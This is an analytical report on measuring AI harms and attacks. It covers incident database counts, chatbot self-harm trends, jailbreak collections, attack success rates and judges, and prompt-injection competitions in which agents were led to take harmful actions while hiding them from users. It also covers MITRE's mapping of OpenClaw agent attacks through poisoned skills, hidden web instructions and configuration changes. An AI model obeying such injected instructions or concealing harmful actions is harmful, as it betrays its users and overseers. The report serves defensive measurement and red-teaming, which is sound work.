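| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the answer is "unclassifiable". A category describes a trend and not a level, so a problem can be Mitigating and still harm more people every year. That is what they found for self-harm:

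| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues are only moderately confident in this result. After allowing for errors in the estimates, their model gives 59% weight to Mitigating, 32% to unclassifiable and 10% to Escalating.

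Even that may be optimistic, since nearly everything depends on figures OpenAI published about its own product. OpenAI measured how often its models responded badly in "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all such conversations with every company's chatbots. This probably overstates the number of harmful responses in both years. The improvement could also be smaller for other companies' chatbots, particularly companion apps designed to agree with their users.

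Mengesha and colleagues call the trend in deepfake investment scams unclassifiable under the framework. Matching entries in the database rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. But nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues think exposure probably grew faster than harm, but they can't support this with numbers. The two papers, which share three authors, address different questions about deepfakes, so they don't contradict each other. For attacks in general, though, declining to classify the trend seems the safer default, because attackers don't report how many attempts they make.

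### One entry, one victim or 20,000

The 12 self-harm entries for 2025 represent an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 separate harms, and the two entries for 2024 represent two. Six of the 12 describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three describe wider patterns. Nearly the whole estimate comes from two of the entries on wider patterns: an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

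The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries there for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained, in which four people were harmed. The monitor therefore had about 19 entries for each person harmed, while the other database had at least 800 harms for each entry.

This isn't unique to self-harm. Entry 1824 in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Entry 1825 covers a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

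The editors discuss this problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), using the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, but the editors could have justified an entry for each family.

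Repeated failures are just as hard to count. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, but more than a dozen fatal accidents share one entry about a federal investigation because the reports did not describe each crash separately. A translation program can make the same sexist error for thousands of people. The editors proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which would keep the list manageable but make the number of entries an even worse measure of the number of harms.

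Other cases have no identifiable victim. One entry concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether those viewers were harmed individually, but consider the possible damage to society serious enough to record. They also point out that some facts can't be obtained even when reporting is mandatory, because logs disappear and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. California's rules work well partly because collisions are unusually easy to identify.

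### A lower bound and an early warning

Defenders of incident counts can accept most of this and still say that the true number of harms is at least the number on record. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases this way, as a lower bound for any estimate. They add that the bound is probably reasonable even if a database contains some duplicates, because so much harm goes unreported.

A count of incidents can in principle serve as a lower bound, but the entries need cleaning first. A count of 77 is not a lower bound if the entries describe only four people. The figure of 10,014 is also doubtful, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply. Even a valid lower bound is often too low to be very useful. California's DMV data contain 793 collision reports, more than ten times the 75 incidents in the database, although they cover only one state.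 A lower bound also can't show a trend, since it can rise just because editors worked through a backlog.

The case for using incident databases as early warning is stronger, because it depends on reading entries instead of counting them. One entry from mid-2026 describes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Another describes someone who reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. Like a single entry in a technique catalogue, either report can prompt a security team to check its own assistant, even if such attacks are rare.

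Some kinds of incident are reported sooner than others. Since 2021, deepfake incidents have reached the database's sources after 17 days on average, a tenth of the delay for autonomous vehicles. Some harms may never be reported. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

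## Jailbreak collections and attack success rates

Jailbreak collections are lists of prompts meant to get forbidden output from a language model. Researchers reuse them to test new models and filters. Most collections leave out failed attempts, even though someone testing a model, unlike someone tracking deepfake scams, can count every failure.

An early collection, *Do Anything Now* (2023), has 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources. JailbreakDB, which Hong, Wu and colleagues compiled in *SoK* (2025), has 445,752 from 48 sources. The newer collection is more than 300 times as large, but the difference in size is almost no evidence of whether models have become easier to jailbreak.

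### Successes, copies and expired entries

Jailbreak collections mostly contain successes because people have little reason to post a refused prompt on a forum or submit it for a prize. JailbreakDB doesn't record which model each prompt targeted, when it was used, or whether it worked, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. Hong and colleagues also released a smaller dataset that does allow this, with the settings and verdict for each of its 166,200 model outputs.

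Companies also differ in whether they accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and that jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only makers of frontier models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A company may therefore have few reported jailbreaks only because they are hard to report.

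Many entries in jailbreak collections are near-copies of one another. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) built 114,000 entries by combining 912 strategies with 125 harmful requests. One more request would add 912 entries without adding a strategy. Collections also include prompts taken from one another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares the first 150 characters of prompts in one collection with 76 prompts from another, and treats any match as the same jailbreak.

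Near-copies turn up even when people are competing to find new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which one participant submitted 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly. They worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Counting all 63 shows how widely the idea works, but the number of ideas a defender has to deal with is closer to one.

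Attacks also stay in collections after they stop working. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six well-known ways of disguising a request on two Anthropic models, making 46,956 attempts against each model. The attempts succeeded 80 times against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models.

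Deleting the old entries would be a mistake, though, since a fix to one model doesn't protect the others. An attack that failed last year could also start working on a more capable model. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the instructions.

### Harmful requests and judges

An attack success rate divides successes by attempts, so it has a denominator, which a collection of jailbreaks lacks. The rate still depends heavily on the test's design, starting with the choice of requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Between 31% and 52% of these counted as successes without any jailbreak, depending on the model. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and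 colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A high success rate on requests like these is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

Another language model usually decides which answers count as harmful. Franco had five models from different companies judge the same 6,840 suspected successes. The strictest classified 20.0% of them as harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. The table shows how the results for three Anthropic models change with the number of judges that must agree. It covers two kinds of attack, persuasive rewording and a search in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompts.

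| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, so that result is fairly reliable. But Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and three times better under the strictest.

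A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula:

reported rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly flagged

Suppose attacks on two models really succeed half the time. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, which gives a reported success rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the first appears much less safe.

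A model's attack success rate also falls when it doesn't reply. In Franco's test, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, the search attacks succeeded about equally often against both (10.1% and 9.7%). The rate over all attempts is still better for estimating harm, because an empty reply doesn't help an attacker, but that rate doesn't show that Fable 5 is harder to break when it does reply.

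### A 1% chance, tried 500 times

The number of tries often matters more than either the requests or the judge. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every try fails. With a 1% chance per try, the results are:

- 1 try: 1 − 0.99 = 1%
- 100 tries: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63.4%
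- 500 tries: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A developer could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 1% for a model that a patient attacker would almost certainly break.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, because it means the chance of success on the next try is the same after 499 failures as it was at the start. In practice, a long run of failures suggests that the request may never work. Suppose the average chance is still 1%, but half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none. After 100 tries, an attacker would have succeeded on about 43% of the requests instead of 63%, and after 500 tries on 50% instead of 99%. Whenever the chance varies between requests, using the average in the formula overestimates the success rate over repeated tries.

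Real results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks broke that model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100 tries, which is far too high. Its estimates can also be too low, since attackers may learn from each refusal.

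Attack success rates also depend on the environment in which a model operates. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. The 200 failures don't prove that an attack is impossible. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 200 independent tries would all fail about 13% of the time.

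### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. Their main example violates the first condition. The second is violated when judges are biased or when requests labeled harmful are actually harmless.

Huang and colleagues compared a new jailbreak method with an established one on the same model, and reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the old one. For the new method, they collected 392 answers to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that answer was harmful. For the old method, they collected only one answer to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year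 survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't make the two rates comparable, because they measure different things.

The 58-point gap doesn't show that the new method is better, though it might be. If each answer to a request independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to a small Llama 2 model, set it to give highly varied answers, and collected 50 answers to each request. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The five-point difference means little because the two studies used different judges, but there is little evidence that a new method helps if it can't clearly beat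 simple repetition. The 83% is also a poor measure of danger because many of the 160 requests were harmless.

### Two competitions that counted failures

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. It records failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition from March and April 2025. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later one, in which participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to take a harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user.

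| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The two competitions had almost the same attack success rate. The first had seven times as many successes as the second, but nearly all of that difference comes from the number of attempts. The similar rates don't show that agents were equally secure in both, because the models, tasks and rules for success had changed.

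The number of attempts also matters when comparing models. In the later competition, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, or roughly 1,670 successes) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000, or roughly 60). Gemini had about 28 times as many successful attacks as Claude but only 17 times the attack success rate, because participants attacked it more.

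A success rate can have more than one reasonable denominator. In the later competition, participants could try an attack privately and then choose whether to submit it for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded, four times the 3.2% rate for all attempts. Zou and colleagues give an average success rate of 12.7% for their own competition, apparently because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts. Comparing this 12.7% with the later competition's 3.2% would suggest a large improvement that the figures don't support.

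Dziemian and colleagues also tested models using only attacks that had already succeeded, as a jailbreak collection does. They selected 2,679 of these attacks and ran them against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The ranking also changed, and the open-weight model Qwen3 VL now had the highest rate, at 53%. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same attacks, but they apply to an attacker who starts with methods that have already worked somewhere.

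The attacks on such a list vary widely in how well they work on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A collection of 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore be more dangerous than one of several hundred that broke Qwen3 VL. Attacks also sometimes failed when rerun on the model they had originally broken, so one recorded success is weak evidence that an attack is reliable.

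Although the competition recorded attempts, its success rates are not base rates for real attacks. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a criminal usually wouldn't have. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a measure of how often attacks happen.

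### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences which had scored well on fixed sets of attacks did poorly against attackers who adapted to them. The number of known attacks a model blocks is therefore weak evidence of how it will hold up against the next attacker. Testing more known attacks does not show whether someone could devise a new one that works.

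In Franco's results, the fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8, while the search that rewrites its prompts succeeded in 8.5%, about 50 times as often. This comparison breaks Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, because a single disguised prompt and a whole search each counted as one attempt. A fairer comparison is by request. The 80 successful disguises worked on at most 1.0% of the 7,826 requests, compared with 8.5% for the search, so the gap is at least eightfold. Some of that gap may still come from extra tries, as the search could send more than six prompts per request.

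Defences can be useful even if somebody always gets through. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, reports that UK AI Security Institute testers had broken every frontier model they examined, but that the effort required had risen sharply. A table of which models can be jailbroken would have "yes" in every row and would not show this increase. The hours that skilled testers need would be a better measure, provided the testers and the goal stay roughly the same.

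### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Jailbreaks range in severity from getting a model to produce an insult to getting it to help sabotage a power station. In June 2026 the lack of an agreed way to tell minor jailbreaks from serious ones became a political problem. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic called what the researchers found a potential narrow jailbreak, and its severity remained in dispute.

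After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it. The scale adds up scores on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks does it work on?
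- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

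Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. If a jailbreak produced the same finding today, its grade would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The output is the same in both cases, so each grade needs a date, and the maintainers of a collection would have to keep updating any grades they stored.

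This scale mixes severity with exploitability, since its last two questions concern how easily someone could carry out an attack. Like CVSS, it also adds up ordered categories, and there is no evidence yet that the totals match real harm. Anthropic has an interest in low grades for its own models, although the rule against lowering the calculated level somewhat limits its ability to assign them. Even so, a defender would learn much more from a list of jailbreaks with these four scores than from the number of jailbreaks.

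0DIN, a bounty programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, uses a different scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each jailbreak tactic from 0 to 10, with 40% of the score based on breadth across vendors and models, 30% on flexibility across subjects, and 30% on the danger of the output. A jailbreak that worked everywhere but produced nothing dangerous could therefore still score 7. Anthropic's rule of stopping at zero avoids this and seems clearly better for deciding what to fix first.

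### Old attacks as regression tests

Programmers often rerun a fixed set of old tests after changing their software, to check that they haven't broken something that used to work. This is called regression testing, and it is probably the best use for a jailbreak collection. It matters much less here that the collection omits failed attacks, because the tester runs every entry and records the result each time.

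0DIN's *claude-fable-5* reports that 33 of 5,049 known-attack tests on that model succeeded, or 0.65%. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a new attack would work, but the developer can examine the 33 successes and run the same tests on the next version. A rise to 300 successes would be a clear warning, while a rise to 40 could easily be due to chance, since the same prompt can work one day and fail the next.

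New model versions sometimes get worse. In Franco's tests, persuasive rewording worked on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1, but the success rate of search attacks on child-safety requests fell by almost half. The attacking model changed between the two rounds, so part of the increase might come from a better attacker. Saving the first round's prompts and reusing them on Fable 5.1 would have removed this doubt.

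The main danger is that a developer trains a model on the test. The model would then block the listed prompts without getting better at blocking new ones. One precaution is to remove test prompts that overlap with the training data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports removing 240 of its 6,532 test prompts because they, or others built from the same template, overlapped in this way. Another precaution is to keep some attacks secret and replace them often. Gray Swan does not publish most of its successful attacks, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran its hidden-instruction competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

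## Which techniques to defend against first: OpenClaw and a cyber risk model

A defender who can't address every technique must choose which to defend against. MITRE tried to help with this choice for OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer and online accounts without continuous supervision. In an investigation published on 9 February, MITRE (2026) identified seven new techniques. It also traced how techniques combine in attacks, which is more useful for setting priorities.

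### Four incidents and their shared steps

MITRE mapped four incidents from a period of ten days.

| Date | Way in | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control panels left open to the internet | Access to stored passwords and full control of the container (the sealed-off environment) in which the agent ran |
| 26 January | A malicious prompt hidden in a downloadable skill | Any code the attacker chose could run on the user's computer |
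| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | Commands ran on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox |
| 3 February | Instructions hidden in a web page | The agent kept taking new commands from the attacker's server |

MITRE then drew the attack paths as a graph to find the techniques that recur. These were prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the steps that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques".

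The four attacks each got in a different way, but all ended with the attacker's commands or code running through the agent. Three of them involved prompts. In the 1 February attack, the attacker forged a request to the agent's local gateway and changed its settings, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it.

An invented example shows why a shared step can matter so much. Suppose attackers can reach an agent by five routes, such as email and downloaded skills, and try each route 100 times a year. Half the attempts get instructions to the agent, which then runs the attacker's command 80% of the time. This gives 5 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 200 successful attacks a year.

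| Defence | Successes if attackers don't adapt | Successes if they switch to open routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Block three of the five routes completely | 80 | 200 |
| Cut the chance that the agent runs the command to 20% | 50 | 50 |

The second defence stops three techniques completely, while the third only weakens one. The third still does better, especially if attackers adapt, because every attack route includes the step it weakens. It would fail against an attacker who doesn't need that step, for instance one who gets the agent to reveal a secret in its reply. It also makes the agent less useful by limiting the tools it can use.

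MITRE's list of countermeasures partly supports this approach. For five of the 14 techniques it lists for OpenClaw, MITRE recommends restricting the agent's tools when the agent handles untrusted data. For six, it recommends guardrails, which filter what the model reads and writes. These counts don't show how well either countermeasure works. For three techniques, MITRE says countermeasures are still under investigation. One of those techniques is changing the agent's configuration, which MITRE had identified as a chokepoint.

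The evidence for these chokepoints is also limited. Researchers found or demonstrated all four attacks, so the shared steps show what researchers tried in the first weeks after OpenClaw became well known. MITRE suggests using an attack's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, but a maturity label can be based on a single case.

### How OpenClaw's developers set priorities

The OpenClaw project's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists 22 threats, sorted by ATLAS tactic. It rates 13 of them for likelihood and impact, then assigns each of those 13 a priority.

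| Tactic | Threats | Immediate | Short-term | Medium-term | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Collection and Exfiltration | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Impact | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial Access | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Defense Evasion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Discovery | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

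The count is somewhat useful here, since Execution has the most threats and one of the three immediate priorities. But four tactics have three threats each, and only two of those tactics include an immediate priority. The same people also chose which threats to list and which to treat as urgent, so some agreement between the count and the priorities is unsurprising.

OpenClaw describes three chains of attack: stealing passwords through a malicious skill, running commands through an injected prompt, and sending data out through a poisoned web page. No threat appears in more than one chain, so the chains have no shared step to block, but a single fix can address more than one step. Isolating skills from the rest of the system would address two of the three steps in the first chain. Checking the agent's output before sensitive actions would address the first step of each of the other two chains.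 These two fixes are OpenClaw's only immediate recommendations, and together they address all three of its top threats.

The ratings depend on judgement that readers can't reconstruct from the matrix. OpenClaw rates both password theft and running unauthorised commands as medium likelihood and critical impact, but it calls the first a critical risk and the second a high one. There may be a good reason for the difference.

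### How unevenly attackers use techniques

OpenClaw's likelihood ratings are opinions, but some data exists for attacks on conventional systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024) collects sightings, which are records of ATT&CK techniques that security companies and other contributors detected in real attacks.

The Center's *Key Results* cover more than 1.6 million sightings between August 2021 and September 2023. The 15 most common techniques account for 82% of them, compared with 90% in the previous edition. Contributors saw 173 of the 201 techniques that ATT&CK then listed for company networks. The 158 seen techniques outside the top 15 share the remaining 18% of sightings, so an average technique in the top 15 appeared about 48 times as often as an average one of the 158. A plain count gives all 201 techniques equal weight, including the 28 that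 no contributor saw.

The top of the list is less stable than these figures make it look. Scheduled Task/Job was the most common technique in the previous edition but is not in this edition's top 15. Attackers may have changed their habits, but differences in the contributors or their tools could also explain the fall.

The Center's *Introduction* to the data warns that it covers events that contributors found, not all attacks. Changes over time may therefore reflect what defenders can detect. In the simplest case:

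sightings = uses × share detected

If attackers use one technique 1,000 times and tools detect 90% of those uses, while they use another 3,000 times and tools detect 20%, the first gets 900 sightings and the second gets 600. The first then looks 1.5 times as common, although attackers use it only a third as often. A defender who follows the ranking will also write more detection rules for techniques that are already easy to detect, which will produce more sightings of them.

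The labels are uncertain too. When an attacker uses PowerShell through a stolen account, one analyst might record the use of PowerShell and another the use of a valid account. Software produced most of the records, and nobody checked them by hand.

Other sources support the general pattern, though not the exact figures. Red Canary found at least one of its ten most common techniques in 46% of its detections over five years. That is a fairly weak concentration, since more than half of the detections involved none of the ten. Red Canary adds that when an unexpected technique enters its top ranks, it is almost always because the company has started monitoring a new kind of system. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of the techniques did not appear in any of them.

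The Sightings data also stops in September 2023, and attackers' habits have changed since. Its eleventh most common technique is Data Encrypted for Impact, in which ransomware locks a victim's files. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that Picus Labs found a 38% fall in the use of that technique when it analysed 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. Even an up-to-date ranking would not measure how much harm each technique causes.

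### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

To rank techniques by risk, a defender also needs to know the chance of success, the damage, and how the steps combine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that includes all three. It covers attacks that criminals and governments carry out with help from AI, not attacks on AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

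The model has nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable governments. Each uses the formula:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is the formula for expected harm used throughout, with the number of attempts split in two. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues treat each relevant ATT&CK tactic as a step that an attacker must complete. They estimate the chance of completing each step given success in the previous ones, then multiply these probabilities.

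In the fullest worked example, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The estimates assume the criminals get no meaningful help from AI.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
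| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% |
| **Whole attack** | **6.4%** | |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but only about 6.4% of attacks succeed at every step. If 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and each successful attack does about $0.8 million of damage, the annual harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

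Because the model multiplies the chances of success at each step, halving any one of them halves the total harm. Cutting a chance by a fixed number of percentage points removes more harm at a step where attackers succeed less often. Lowering Execution from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of the harm, or about $20 million, while lowering Collection from 90% to 80% removes a ninth, or about $11 million. If the two improvements cost the same, a defender gains more by working on Execution, even though attackers succeed more often at Collection.

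### All, any or only one

Most tactics contain several techniques, and the effect of adding one depends on how they combine. Murray and colleagues use three rules:

- **AND:** the attacker needs every technique in the group.
- **OR:** any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- **CHOICE:** any one is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

For AND, the chances multiply. For OR, with two independent techniques *A* and *B*, the formula is:

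P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both techniques would work. With more techniques, it is easier to calculate 1 minus the chance that all of them fail, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. For CHOICE, the result depends on how the attacker chooses, and the table shows the result for an attacker who picks the technique most likely to work.

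Suppose researchers discover a technique that works 40% of the time, and an editor adds it to a group of two.

| Group | Existing techniques | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 60% and 50% | 30% | 12% |
| OR, weak techniques | 10% and 10% | 19% | 51.4% |
| OR, strong techniques | 90% and 90% | 99% | 99.4% |
| CHOICE | 60% and 50% | 60% | 60% |

The technique count rises from two to three in every row. The chance of success more than doubles in the second row, barely moves in the third and stays the same in the fourth. In the first row it falls, because the attacker now has one more thing to get right. (If the new entry only describes part of an existing step more finely, the other estimates should rise to compensate, and nothing about the attack has changed.)

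The effect of a new technique is probably smaller than the second row shows, because the row makes the strong assumption that techniques succeed or fail independently. Two ways of gaining an administrator's powers may both depend on the company being slow to install updates. If so, a company that resists one will usually resist the other, and a third method of the same kind adds little.

The same distinction applies to the OpenClaw incidents. The ways in form an OR group for an attacker with time to try several, because only one has to work. The attacker must then also run a command, which is an AND step. Once attackers can almost always get in, another way in hardly changes the risk, even if it looks alarming as a new entry in ATLAS.

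### When a count would rank risk correctly

Under some conditions, a plain count correctly ranks companies by risk. Suppose attackers can try every technique available against a company, and each technique independently succeeds 10% of the time. At least one technique then works in 41% of attacks if there are five techniques, 65% if there are ten, and 88% if there are twenty. Of two such companies, the one facing more techniques is always at greater risk, although doubling the count doesn't double the risk.

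For the count to be sure of ranking the companies correctly, all of these would have to hold:

- the techniques form an OR group, and attackers try all of them;
- each technique has the same chance of success at both companies, independently of the others;
- the remaining steps, the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage are the same for both;
- the catalogue divides techniques equally finely for both.

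The second condition fails easily. If the company with ten techniques has better defences, so that each technique works only 3% of the time, its attackers succeed in 26% of attacks, compared with 41% for the company with five techniques. In a CHOICE group of equally effective techniques, the count makes no difference to the risk. In an AND group, a higher count means lower risk, because an attack that requires more techniques is harder to complete.

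The opening comparison of two AI systems added up the harm from each technique, which makes the number of techniques proportional to risk if attempts, success rates and damage are the same for every technique. Adding up harm this way works only if every technique is a complete attack, and few techniques in ATT&CK or ATLAS are.

### Why the model omits most techniques

Murray and colleagues built their model on ATT&CK but use very few of its techniques. They divide a tactic into techniques only when four conditions are met. AI must be able to help more with some of the techniques than with others, and the techniques must be essential to the scenario. Enough must be known about how attackers proceed to avoid inventing detail. The step must also be a potential bottleneck, because dividing a step that nearly always succeeds complicates the model without changing its result much.

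In the ransomware example, they treat almost every step as a whole tactic. The exception is Impact, where they separate out the ransom negotiation because AI might help with the persuasion.

They also leave out three whole tactics. Persistence is optional, since attackers increasingly finish within a day and may not need access that survives a restart. Credential Access overlaps with Privilege Escalation. Defense Evasion is essential, but an attacker has to avoid detection at almost every step, so the other estimates already include that difficulty and a separate step would count it twice.

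Defense Evasion therefore has no step of its own in this model, although it had more techniques than any other tactic in the July 2026 version of ATLAS.

### Rough estimates against an exact count

The model's numbers are mostly informed guesses, which is the obvious objection to it. Attackers publish little about their work and almost nothing about their failures. Murray and colleagues had to estimate even the number of criminal groups from a chain of assumptions, and their estimates range from 1 to 40.

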